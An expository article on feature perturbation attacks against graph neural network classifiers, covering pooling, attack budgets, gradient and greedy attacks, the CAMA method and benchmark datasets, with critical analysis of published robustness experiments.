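# Feature Perturbation Attacks on Graph Classifiers and the Role of Pooling

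## How a graph neural network classifies a graph, and what an attacker may change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. The graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually a list of numbers for each node. In graph classification, the network assigns one label to the whole graph, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a molecule. In node classification, which researchers have studied much more, it labels each node. To classify a graph, the network computes a vector for each node, combines these vectors into one, which is called pooling, and uses the pooled vector to pick a class. In a feature perturbation attack, the attacker does not change the edges but makes small changes to the nodes' numbers, chosen to make the network pick a different class.

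Any such change has to pass through the pooling step before it can affect the class, but few people have asked whether some ways of pooling let less of it through. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) points out that most defences for GNNs work on earlier stages of the network. It is the main paper that holds the rest of the network fixed and changes only the pooling, and the notation below mostly follows it.

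### From atoms to a class

Take ethanol without its hydrogen atoms: two carbons and an oxygen in a row, C–C–O. Each atom becomes a node and each bond an edge. (Whether hydrogens get nodes of their own differs from dataset to dataset, as Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020) note in *TUDataset*, the paper behind the benchmarks described below.) The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every atom, with a 1 where a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom. If the only feature is the chemical element, and only carbon and oxygen occur, a carbon's row can be $(1,0)$ and an oxygen's $(0,1)$:

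$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A row like these, with a single 1 marking the category, is called a one-hot vector. In general, for a graph with $n$ nodes and $d$ features per node, $A$ is $n\times n$ and $X$ is $n\times d$.

The network starts from the rows of $X$, where row $h_u^{(0)}$ holds the features of node $u$, and updates them in layers. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its old vector and a summary of its neighbours' vectors, a process called message passing. After $L$ layers, the node embedding $h_u^{(L)}$ depends on the features of all nodes up to $L$ edges away. Bahi (2026) emphasizes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the summary ignores the order of the neighbours and that all nodes share the same update rule, which is why one trained network can process graphs of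 any size.

Two update rules matter here. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), a layer computes

$$h_u^{(\ell)}=\sigma\bigg(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_u}}\,W^{(\ell)}\Big[\frac{h_u^{(\ell-1)}}{\sqrt{1+d_u}}+\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{h_v^{(\ell-1)}}{\sqrt{1+d_v}}\Big]\bigg),$$

where $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, $d_u$ is their number, $W^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The square roots shrink messages to and from nodes with many neighbours. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) has no such shrinking:

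$$h_u^{(\ell)}=T^{(\ell)}\Big((1+\zeta)\,h_u^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big).$$

Here $T^{(\ell)}$ is a small neural network, and $\zeta$ sets the extra weight on a node's own vector (often $\zeta=0$).

Suppose a one-layer network processes ethanol, with the learned parts left out so that $W$ and $T$ return their input unchanged and $\zeta=0$. The GCN rule gives $(0.91,0)$ for the end carbon, $(0.74,0.41)$ for the middle carbon and $(0.41,0.50)$ for the oxygen. The GIN rule gives $(2,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Both rules mix some of the oxygen's features into the middle carbon's, but GIN's numbers grow with the number of neighbours and GCN's mostly don't.

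Next comes pooling, which turns the $n$ node embeddings into a single graph embedding $h_G$. Flat pooling, also called a readout, does this in one step. The three standard choices are

$$\text{sum: } h_G=\sum_{u}h_u^{(L)},\qquad \text{mean: } h_G=\frac1n\sum_{u}h_u^{(L)},\qquad \text{max: } (h_G)_j=\max_u\,(h_u^{(L)})_j .$$

Sum pooling of ethanol's GCN embeddings gives $(2.06,0.91)$, mean pooling gives $(0.69,0.30)$ and max pooling gives $(0.91,0.50)$. Max pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, so its output may not match any single atom's embedding. Here the 0.91 comes from the end carbon and the 0.50 from the oxygen. Of the three, only sum pooling reflects the size of the graph. A graph made of two unconnected copies of ethanol has twice the sum but the same mean and maximum. Other pooling methods weight, select or sort nodes, or shrink the graph in stages (hierarchical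 pooling).

Pooling has to ignore the order of the nodes, because the numbering of a molecule's atoms is arbitrary. Renumbering them replaces $X$ with $PX$ and $A$ with $PAP^\top$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, and message passing then produces the same node embeddings in a different order. If pooling concatenated the embeddings, the predicted class could depend on the numbering, and an attacker could change it by renumbering the atoms without changing any features. Training on every ordering is impractical, since a molecule with 30 atoms has about $2.7\times10^{32}$ of them. A sum, mean or maximum is the same in any order. It also has the same length for graphs of any size, and the last stage needs an input of fixed length.

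That last stage is the classifier head, usually a small fully connected network. It maps the graph embedding $h_G$ to one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Because the head receives only $h_G$ and not the individual nodes, two feature matrices that produce the same embedding get the same prediction, however different they are.

### What the attacker is trying to do

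Suppose the network $f$ classifies a graph $(A,X)$ correctly, with label $y$. A feature attack is an attempt to solve

$$\max_{X'\in\mathcal B(X)}\ \mathcal L\big(f(A,X'),\,y\big).$$

The budget $\mathcal B(X)$ is the set of feature matrices that count as close enough to $X$. The loss $\mathcal L$ rises as the network gives the right class less probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker raises the loss in order to change the prediction. With two classes, the prediction flips once the cross-entropy passes $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so an attack that raises it from 0.05 to 0.60 leaves the prediction unchanged. Algorithms such as projected gradient descent (PGD) search for an $X'$ with high loss but rarely find the true maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that the network is safe.

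In their theory, Ennadir and colleagues define robustness by the average change in the network's output over all perturbed graphs within the budget, whereas the formula above uses the worst case. They argue that a bound on the average should also offer some insight into worst-case attacks, because those attacks belong to the same neighbourhood. This argument is weak, because a tiny set of very harmful inputs barely changes an average. The weakness probably doesn't matter much for their theorems, though, because the proofs first bound the change for any one perturbed input and take the average only at the end.

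The formula also assumes that the attacker acts after training, when the weights of the network $f$ are fixed. This makes it an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, which corrupts the weights during training. The following sections cover only evasion attacks.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute how the loss responds to each entry of $X$. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit graphs and see the outputs. Ennadir and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, with no access to the trained model. But one of their two feature attacks, PGD, needs gradients, which come from the model's weights or from a substitute trained to imitate it. Their PGD figures are best read as white-box results. The other attack adds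 random noise to the features, which fits the black-box description.

A structural attack changes $A$ instead of $X$, for example by adding or deleting bonds. In a GCN, deleting an edge removes a message and changes the neighbour counts $d_u$ and $d_v$, which shifts the weights on the remaining messages. A feature attack changes only the content of the messages, not their weights. For this reason, feature attacks are easier to analyse, and results for one kind of attack do not carry over to the other. Most of the experiments in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* use structural attacks that can change up to 30% of the edges. A smaller set uses feature attacks.

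### Three ways to set the budget

One way to limit the attacker is to cap the change at each node, requiring $\|x'_u-x_u\|\le\epsilon$ for all $u$, where $x_u$ is row $u$ of $X$. The attacker may change every node's features, so the total change allowed grows with the size of the graph. A second way is to cap the total change, for instance by requiring $\sqrt{\sum_u\|x'_u-x_u\|^2}\le\epsilon$, and let the attacker spread it over many nodes or concentrate it on one. A third is to let the attacker change the features of at most $k$ nodes, with or without a cap on the size of each change.

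These budgets can look interchangeable, and they aren't. Consider a graph with 39 nodes (the average in PROTEINS, one of the benchmarks below) and one number per node. Skip message passing and pool the features directly. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the largest possible shift in the pooled number is:

| Budget | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| every node may move by 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| total change of 0.1, spread freely | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
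| one node may move by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0026 | 0.1 |

Max pooling is exposed to the same degree in all three rows, because moving the node that holds the maximum is enough. Mean pooling ties with it in the first row and is about 39 times less sensitive in the last. So an experimenter who caps every node and one who lets a single node change could rank mean and max pooling differently and both be right. (The raw shifts in the sum column overstate the danger somewhat. Sums are larger numbers to begin with, and a classifier head trained on them may need a larger shift before the class changes.)

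This makes it awkward that Ennadir and colleagues give neither a norm nor a size for the budget in their feature experiments. The 0.3 they report is the share of edges in the structural attacks. In their theory, the budget limits the matrix distance $\|X-PX'\|_2$, minimised over all renumberings $P$ of the nodes so that reordering alone does not count as a change. This limit applies to the whole matrix, although the proofs seem to use only its consequence that no single node moves by more than $\epsilon$.

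### When a feature change could really happen

Whether a small change to $X$ is meaningful depends on what its entries represent. If they are measurements, it usually is. A point cloud, for example, is a set of points that a 3D scanner has recorded from a surface, with edges between nearby points. The collection that Morris and colleagues describe includes point cloud data for robot grasping. Scanners are imprecise, so the device could have recorded a point one millimetre further left, and the scanner's error gives a natural value for $\epsilon$.

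A small change to a one-hot feature vector is never valid. Changing ethanol's oxygen from $(0,1)$ to $(0.05,0.95)$, for example, would describe an atom that is five percent carbon, which cannot exist. The only valid change is a complete switch from one element to another. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, so a per-node cap below 1.41 allows no valid changes. For categorical features, the sensible budget is the number of switched nodes.

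Even a complete switch can be a poor attack. Replacing ethanol's middle carbon with oxygen and filling the free bonds with hydrogens gives methyl hydroperoxide, a much less stable substance. If the network now predicts another class, that prediction may well be correct. The optimisation problem above assumes that $y$ remains the right label, and for molecules somebody has to check this assumption.

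Program graphs constrain the attacker in a different way. Ennadir and colleagues mention malware detection as a use of graph classification, with a program's control-flow graph as the input. Its nodes represent blocks of code, and its edges represent possible jumps between them. Features that summarise the code in a block can only take values that some working program would produce. An attack that ignores this constraint when changing $X$ is likely to overstate what anyone could do in practice.

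Unrealistic perturbations are still useful for measuring robustness. If a network withstands every change up to 1.41 at each node, including fractional ones, it also withstands every switch of atom types, since those all lie within the budget. But a network that fails on an unrealistic input, such as an atom encoded as five percent carbon, may have no weakness that a real molecule could trigger.

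### The benchmark graphs

The experiments described later use six datasets from TUDataset, a collection of more than 120 graph datasets that Morris and colleagues assembled in a common format. It is still a standard benchmark, and *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026) is a recent paper that uses it. The figures below come from TU Dortmund's *Benchmark Data Sets for Graph Kernels*.

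| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Average nodes | Average edges | A node is | Categorical node features | Continuous node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 2 | 39.1 | 72.8 | a structural element of a protein | yes | 1 |
| DD | 1,178 | 2 | 284.3 | 715.7 | an amino acid | yes | none |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 2 | 29.9 | 32.3 | an atom | yes | none |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 6 | 32.6 | 62.1 | a structural element of a protein | yes | 18 |
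| ER_MD | 446 | 2 | 21.3 | 234.9 | an atom | yes | none |
| MSRC_9 | 221 | 8 | 40.6 | 97.9 | a patch of an image | yes | none |

PROTEINS and DD represent the same data at different resolutions. A node in PROTEINS is a helix, sheet or turn, with edges to its neighbours along the amino acid chain and to the three nearest elements in space. DD has a node for each amino acid and edges between those that lie close together, so its graphs are about seven times larger. If the budget caps the change to each node, an attacker can therefore make a larger total change to a DD graph. The task in PROTEINS is to tell whether a protein is an enzyme. ENZYMES has the same kind of nodes, but the task is to assign an enzyme to one of six classes according to the reaction it catalyses.

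All six datasets have categorical node features, and four have no other node features. PROTEINS adds one continuous number per node, and ENZYMES adds 18, which describe physical and chemical properties. Whether an experiment uses these continuous features depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library for GNNs, leaves them off by default in its loader, *torch_geometric.datasets.TUDataset*. The library's *Dataset Cheatsheet* accordingly lists three features for both PROTEINS and ENZYMES, which matches helix, sheet and turn. Morris and colleagues also left the continuous features of the small datasets out of their baseline experiments.

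Ennadir and colleagues adapted their baseline pooling layers from the same library and do not report which features they loaded. They ran feature attacks on PROTEINS, DD, NCI1, ER_MD and MSRC_9. If they kept the library's default, all of these attacks perturbed one-hot vectors, and the perturbed graphs contained the fractional atoms and amino acids that the previous section ruled out. ENZYMES has 18 continuous features, which make it the best candidate for a realistic feature attack, but they used it only in their structural experiments.

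In ER_MD, nearly every pair of atoms seems to have an edge, whether or not a chemical bond joins them. The molecules average 21.3 nodes and 235 edges, and a graph with 21 nodes has 210 pairs of nodes. (The average can exceed 210 because larger molecules have disproportionately many pairs.) In a complete graph, every node has $n-1$ neighbours and every weight in the GCN sum equals $1/n$, so every node receives the same average of all the features, and the node embeddings are identical after one layer. Mean and max pooling then return the same vector, and sum pooling returns $n$ times that vector. Unless the network also uses the information on the edges, a comparison of mean and max pooling on ER_MD with a GCN can show very little beyond random variation in training.

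Critics have found more general faults in the collection. *State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) summarises an analysis of 54 graph datasets by Ivanov and colleagues, who found that many contain isomorphic graphs (identical except for the numbering of their nodes) with different labels. If the node features also match, any network that ignores node order must give both graphs the same answer and get one of them wrong, even without an attack. Ivanov and colleagues also object that some of the datasets are too small to train deep networks. Small datasets also make robustness harder to measure precisely. Ennadir and colleagues use 10-fold cross-validation, in which each test fold holds a tenth of the graphs. For MSRC_9 that is 22 graphs, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy on that fold by about 4.5 percentage points.

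## How feature attacks are computed

### Random noise and random search

An attacker who knows nothing about the network can still add random numbers to $X$. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) sets $X'=X+\psi Z$, where every entry of $Z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\psi$ controls the strength. With $d$ features per node, this moves a typical node's feature vector by about $\psi\sqrt d$, which is about 5 for 100 features and $\psi=0.5$.

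They tested it mainly on node classification. On Cora, a network of papers that cite one another, the noise lowered a GCN's accuracy from about 79% to 68.4% at $\psi=0.5$ and to 41.7% at $\psi=1$. Their PGD attack, with a "perturbation rate" of 15%, lowered it to 54.1%. The noise at $\psi=1$ most likely lowered accuracy further because it had a much larger budget, so this comparison doesn't show that noise is the stronger method.

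At equal budgets, random noise is a weak attack because it is nearly perpendicular to the loss gradient when there are many entries. A small change $\delta$ to $X$ changes the loss by roughly $\langle G,\delta\rangle$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$ and the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. The best change of a given length therefore points along $G$. A PROTEINS graph with 39 nodes and three features per node has 117 entries, so a random change typically shifts the loss by about 9% as much as the best change of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss.

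Random search improves on this by drawing many changes, submitting each one and keeping the one with the highest loss. On the same graph, the best of 100 draws reaches about 23% of the optimum, and the best of 10,000 reaches only about 36%. Ennadir and colleagues use this kind of search for their random attack on edges. They describe the feature version only as adding random noise, which may mean a single draw.

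Random sampling can also estimate how often an average perturbation changes the output. For this, Abbahaddou and colleagues aim to sample uniformly from the feature matrices in which no node has moved by more than $\epsilon$. Their formula for the largest move in a sample seems to contain an error. With $n$ nodes, the chance that every node moves by less than $r$ is $(r/\epsilon)^{nd}$, but the derivation sets $n=1$ on the grounds that $n$ makes no difference. For the PROTEINS graph, the median largest move should be $0.99\epsilon$, but the published formula gives $0.79\epsilon$. The sampled perturbations are therefore smaller than uniform ones, so the estimated vulnerability is probably somewhat too low.

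### Following the gradient

With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute $G=\nabla_X\mathcal L(f(A,X),y)$ by backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The one-step gradient sign method then sets

$$X'=X+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(G).$$

Every entry moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down. If the budget caps each entry separately, no other change gives a larger first-order increase in the loss. If the budget instead caps the Euclidean length of each node's move, the step that maximizes this increase is $x'_u=x_u+\epsilon\,G_u/\|G_u\|$, where $G_u$ is the gradient's row for node $u$.

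One step relies on the gradient staying the same across the whole budget, which it usually doesn't. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\mathcal B(X)}\Big(X^{(t)}+\alpha\,G^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal B(X)}$ is the projection, which replaces a matrix outside the budget with the closest one inside it. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper about attacks that distort a network's confidence, notes that this recipe applies directly to continuous node features, although its own experiments change edges. In full:

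1. Start from $X^{(0)}=X$ or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient $G^{(t)}$ of the loss at $X^{(t)}$.
3. Add $\alpha G^{(t)}$, or $\alpha$ times its sign or its normalised version.
4. Project back. For a cap on each entry, clip the change to $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. For a cap on each node, shrink any row of the change that is longer than $\epsilon$. For a cap on the total, shrink the whole matrix by one factor. For a limit of $k$ nodes, keep the $k$ longest rows and undo the rest.
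5. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
6. If nothing has worked, restart from another random point, and finally return the matrix with the highest loss.

To see one step in numbers, take ethanol's graph and feature matrix again, but pretend that the two numbers per atom are measurements that can take any value. The network has one GCN layer without learned weights or ReLU, followed by sum pooling, and the right class leads by the margin

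$$m=(h_G)_1-(h_G)_2-0.35 .$$

Sum pooling gives $h_G=(2.06,0.91)$, so $m=0.80$. The correct class has probability 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. Each atom may move by at most 0.2, and $\alpha=0.45$.

The gradient at atom $u$ is $0.31\,c_u\,(-1,1)$. The factor 0.31 is the probability of the wrong class, and $c_u$ is the total weight of the atom's features in the sum, which is 0.91 for the end carbon and the oxygen and 1.15 for the middle carbon.

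| | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−0.28, 0.28) | (−0.36, 0.36) | (−0.28, 0.28) |
| Step | (−0.127, 0.127) | (−0.160, 0.160) | (−0.127, 0.127) |
| Length of step | 0.179 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
| After projection | (−0.127, 0.127) | (−0.141, 0.141) | (−0.127, 0.127) |

Only the middle carbon's move exceeds its budget, so only that move shrinks. (A total budget of 0.2 would instead shrink all three moves by a factor of 0.59.) The margin falls to 0.01 and the loss rises to 0.69, just below $\ln2$, so the prediction doesn't change. A second step takes all three atoms to the edge of the budget, the margin drops to −0.04 and the class changes. Since this toy network is linear in $X$, no attack within the budget could do worse damage, and a single sign step with $\epsilon=0.141$ per entry would have had the same effect. PGD's extra steps are worthwhile only when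 the network is nonlinear in $X$.

Max pooling is one source of bends. With sum or mean pooling, the gradient passes through every node embedding, but with max pooling it passes only through the few nodes that hold the maxima. In ethanol, the end carbon has the largest first coordinate, 0.91, and the middle carbon has the next largest, 0.74. Lowering the end carbon's value helps the attacker until it reaches 0.74. The middle carbon then holds the maximum, but a gradient computed at the start doesn't reflect this change, so a one-step attack can make max pooling look safer than it is.

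Cross-entropy also produces very small gradients when the network is confident in the right class. If that class had a probability of 0.9999, the factor 0.31 would become 0.0001, and plain gradient steps would hardly move $X$. Normalising the gradient or taking its sign helps, unless the gradient is so small that it rounds to zero. Another remedy is to compute the loss without probabilities. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, attack graph classifiers by maximising $-l_y+\sum_{c\neq y}l_c$, where $l_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. With two classes, this is the negative margin. With eight, as in MSRC_9, raising any of the seven wrong scores increases the loss, though the attack needs only one of them to exceed $l_y$.

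Papers also use "PGD" for different algorithms. Abbahaddou and colleagues use it for *proximal* gradient descent. Ennadir and colleagues describe their PGD attack on structure as greedily changing the edges with the largest gradients, and say they reuse the same strategies for features. On PROTEINS with sum pooling, they report 68.4% accuracy under their gradient attack on features and 69.5% under random noise. Random perturbations are much weaker than gradient attacks at equal budgets, so a gap of about one point suggests that the gradient attack was weak or that the noise had a larger budget.

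### When features are categories

A one-hot row allows only complete switches, so the attacker has to search among them. The method that takes the least computation is a greedy search guided by the gradient $G$. Switching node $u$ from category $a$ to category $b$ changes the loss by about $G_{ub}-G_{ua}$. The attacker computes this for every node and category, makes the switch with the largest estimated increase, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the budget runs out. If the features are separate yes/no entries, flipping $X_{uj}$ changes the loss by about $(1-2X_{uj})\,G_{uj}$.

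In the ethanol example, the estimated gain from turning a carbon into oxygen is 0.56 for the end carbon and 0.71 for the middle one, so greedy search picks the middle one. This switch produces methyl hydroperoxide, for which a different prediction may be right. The loss rises by 1.33, nearly twice the estimate, because the loss curve steepens as the margin shrinks. The ranking is still correct here, but estimates this far off can put the wrong switch first.

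Integrated gradients correct for the curvature. Instead of the gradient at the starting point, the attacker averages it along the straight line from $X$ to the altered matrix $\hat X$:

$$\mathcal L(\hat X)-\mathcal L(X)=\sum_{u,j}(\hat X_{uj}-X_{uj})\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial X_{uj}}\big(X+t(\hat X-X)\big)\,dt .$$

For a single flip, this method recovers the exact 1.33, but running the network once on the graph with that feature flipped gives the same value with less computation. The method saves work only when the attacker uses one line to score many candidate flips. The attacker averages gradients along the line to a matrix in which many features have flipped, then ranks all the flips by those averages, which are again only approximate scores.

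On small graphs, the attacker may not need gradients. A PROTEINS graph with 39 nodes and three categories allows 78 single switches and 2,964 pairs of switches at different nodes, few enough to try them all. Ten switches allow about $6.5\times10^{11}$ combinations, so the attacker needs some guide to choose among them. For very small budgets, exhaustive search also shows whether any attack within the budget can change the class.

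The other main approach is relaxation. In the version Foth and colleagues describe for edges, the attacker gives every possible edge a probability of flipping, runs PGD on these probabilities with a cap on the expected number of flips, and then samples actual graphs. For categorical features, the attacker would give each node a probability for every category, use these as the node's row of $X$, and cap the expected number of switched nodes. Sampling the final categories is safer than rounding each node to its most likely one, because PGD may spread a budget of one switch over three atoms, a third each, and rounding would then undo the attack completely. The attacker can draw many samples, discard those over budget and keep the one with the highest loss.

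Abbahaddou and colleagues avoid the difficulty of attacking categorical features by normalising them and treating them as continuous, which makes more attacks available. They also remark that PGD has limited success against edges because edges are discrete. Categorical features are discrete too, so a PGD result on normalised features does not show how well PGD would do if it had to end on valid ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) had already attacked node classifiers by altering features and edges together, and their attack needed only a few changes.

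### Choosing which nodes to alter

When the budget limits the number of nodes, the attacker can use the gradient to choose them. Changing node $u$'s features by $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|G_u\|$, so the attacker picks the nodes with the largest $\|G_u\|$. In the ethanol example, that is the middle carbon, whose gradient row has norm 0.50, compared with 0.40 for each of the other two atoms.

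An attacker without access to gradients can rank nodes by their position in the graph, using degree, betweenness (how many shortest paths run through a node) or PageRank (how often a random walk visits it). These rankings ignore the features and the class, and they favour hubs, where a change may attract attention.

What an attack perturbs sometimes depends on what the attacker can access. *The Confidence Trap* perturbs only edges because a fraudster can fake transactions at a bank but will find it harder to alter a user's age. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also uses an example from finance but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a realistic attacker would change identity data and loan histories because they matter a great deal in credit models. The two examples involve different columns of $X$. A budget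 for such a graph should specify which features the attacker can edit, as well as how many.

### Ranking nodes with class activation maps

Wang and colleagues built their attack, CAMA, around the choice of nodes. It borrows class activation maps, which researchers first used to show which region of an image led a network to its answer. On a graph, the map gives each node a score for each class:

$$M_{uc}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_c\cdot h_u^{(L)}\big),$$

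where $w_c$ holds the classifier head's weights for class $c$. The justification comes from the pooling. If the network uses sum pooling and the head is a single linear layer with constant $b_c$, then

$$l_c=b_c+w_c\cdot\sum_u h_u^{(L)}=b_c+\sum_u w_c\cdot h_u^{(L)},$$

so each node's score is exactly its contribution to the class. Mean pooling only adds a factor $1/n$. Under max pooling the sum no longer splits this way, and a node can score highly even though none of its coordinates reaches $h_G$. Wang and colleagues accordingly use sum pooling and a one-layer head in all their networks, and they removed a max-pooling readout from one of them because it locates important nodes less well.

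A variant, CAMA-Grad, replaces the head's weights with gradients. This makes the formula computable for any differentiable pooling, but CAMA-Grad averages the gradients over all nodes before scoring them. Under max pooling, nodes with no influence on $h_G$ would still receive scores based on the gradients of other nodes.

The attack proceeds as follows. It ranks the nodes by their score for each class and merges these rankings into one more, in which a node's place depends on its best rank for any class. With $C$ classes this makes $C+1$ rankings. The attack takes the top $r$ nodes of one ranking and adds the same noise to each of them. Feature $j$ changes by

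$$\epsilon_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n G_{ij}\Big)$$

if it is among the $K$ features for which this sum is largest in absolute value, and by nothing otherwise. If the prediction stays the same, the attack moves on to the next ranking. The noise itself is thus a single sign step on gradients summed over the graph, without iteration or projection.

The node with the highest score on the map isn't necessarily the best one to attack, because the map measures how much a node contributes now, while the gradient measures how much a change at that node would matter. Suppose that in the ethanol example the two classes' scores are the two coordinates of $h_G$, apart from a constant. The end carbon then contributes most to the first class (0.91) and the oxygen most to the second (0.50), but the same change moves the margin 27% further at the middle carbon than at either of those atoms.

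Wang and colleagues ran the feature attacks on five datasets of molecules and proteins, with 10-fold cross-validation. They tested a GCN and a GIN with five layers each, an implicit graph neural network (IGNN), designed to capture long-range dependencies, and graph U-Nets (g-U-Nets), which drop nodes in four stages before the final sum. The experiments used $\lambda=0.1$, 10% of the nodes and 10% of the features. Each cell below gives the percentage of all validation graphs that the network classified correctly, first on clean graphs, then with the noise on randomly chosen nodes, then with CAMA.

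| Dataset | GCN | GIN | IGNN | g-U-Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.0 / 77.7 / 72.4 | 89.9 / 84.6 / 80.3 | 81.5 / 74.0 / 71.3 | 88.9 / 81.9 / 77.1 |
| PROTEINS | 78.2 / 76.9 / 75.9 | 77.8 / 77.2 / 76.4 | 78.0 / 74.0 / 71.4 | 77.5 / 76.6 / 75.3 |
| NCI1 | 79.0 / 62.9 / 45.4 | 77.6 / 58.6 / 41.5 | 75.1 / 41.1 / 18.3 | 72.2 / 16.7 / 2.6 |
| COX2 | 88.9 / 71.6 / 36.2 | 83.5 / 80.1 / 73.8 | 83.5 / 76.5 / 55.7 | 83.1 / 71.5 / 55.4 |
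| NCI-H23 | 95.3 / 93.3 / 90.9 | 94.9 / 94.8 / 93.9 | 95.1 / 91.1 / 82.3 | 95.0 / 94.1 / 89.1 |

CAMA does more damage than choosing nodes at random in every cell, and more than ranking them by degree, betweenness or PageRank. On NCI1 it reduces the accuracy of g-U-Nets to almost zero. On PROTEINS it has little effect, perhaps because the attack budget is tiny. PROTEINS has four numbers per node, counting both categorical and continuous features, so changing 10% of the features means shifting about one number by 0.1 at about four nodes.

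The comparison favors CAMA, however, because with two classes it gets three attempts per graph, while the baselines, as Wang and colleagues describe them, each have one ranking and so presumably one attempt. For the GCN on NCI1, perturbing random nodes flips about 20% of the correctly classified graphs. Three independent attempts would flip 49% and leave an accuracy of about 40%, lower than CAMA's 45.4%. This overstates the effect of retrying, since real attempts are not independent and the same fragile graphs tend to fail each time. Even so, retries alone could account for much of CAMA's lead on NCI1. On COX2 they could not, because the same calculation for the GCN leaves an accuracy of 46%, while CAMA lowers it to 36.2%. Giving random selection three attempts as well would have shown how much of CAMA's lead comes from retries.

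MUTAG, NCI1 and NCI-H23 have only one-hot features in these experiments, so noise of 0.1 also makes the inputs invalid by producing fractional atoms. The collapse on NCI1 is evidence that the network's output changes very sharply with small changes in its input, but it is little evidence of what would happen if real atoms were switched.

Wang and colleagues also measured the degree of the nodes CAMA picks. On NCI1 the average is 1.92, compared with 2.14 for random nodes and 2.96 for nodes picked by RWCS, a method based on random walks. CAMA's nodes also have slightly fewer neighbours than random nodes on MUTAG, but slightly more on PROTEINS and COX2. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage to avoid hubs, because changes to other nodes are less conspicuous. The attack is also fast, taking 0.67 seconds on MUTAG compared with 0.63 for random selection.

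CAMA's structural attack uses the same rankings. It flips edges among the top nodes, adding them between dissimilar nodes and deleting them between similar ones. A stronger version learns which edges to flip within a subgraph of the highest-ranked nodes. With a budget of 10% of the edges, this version lowers the GCN's accuracy on NCI1 by 61 percentage points, compared with 34 for the feature attack. IGNN is relatively robust to structural attacks but relatively vulnerable to feature attacks, so robustness to one type does not predict robustness to the other.

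### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the target's weights can train another network, called a surrogate, compute the attack on it, and submit the resulting graphs to the target. This works to the extent that both networks react to the same changes. Wang and colleagues computed CAMA's changes on the GCN and tried them on the other three networks. On NCI1, the drop for GIN shrank from 36 points to 17, for IGNN from 57 to 24, and for g-U-Nets from 70 to 24. On NCI-H23, almost nothing transferred to GIN or g-U-Nets.

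These figures also show that, for g-U-Nets on NCI1, the direction of the noise matters much more than the choice of nodes. Noise on random nodes lowers performance by 56 points when the gradient comes from the target model and by 13 when it comes from the GCN. With the target's gradient, choosing nodes with CAMA instead of at random increases the drop by only 14 points.

On COX2, CAMA lowers GIN's accuracy by 12.9 points when it computes the perturbation from the GCN, but by only 9.7 when it uses GIN itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the GCN's activation map. But an attacker who knows GIN's weights can also use the GCN's perturbation, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transferred one. CAMA was therefore well short of the best attack on GIN, and the accuracies in the table are upper limits on what the networks would keep under a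 stronger attack with the same budget.

The target and the surrogate both end in a sum in all these tests, so they don't show whether perturbations transfer from, say, sum pooling to max pooling. (The perturbations do carry over to a network with hierarchical pooling, and another attack uses a surrogate to mislead the hierarchical pooling steps themselves.)

Alternatively, the attacker can query the target. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate each entry of the gradient by slightly raising and lowering that feature and comparing the losses. This takes two queries per entry, or 234 for the PROTEINS graph with 117 entries. PGD can then run on the estimate. For categorical features, one greedy round needs 78 queries, one for each possible switch. At this scale, hiding the weights offers little protection unless the operator also limits the number of queries.

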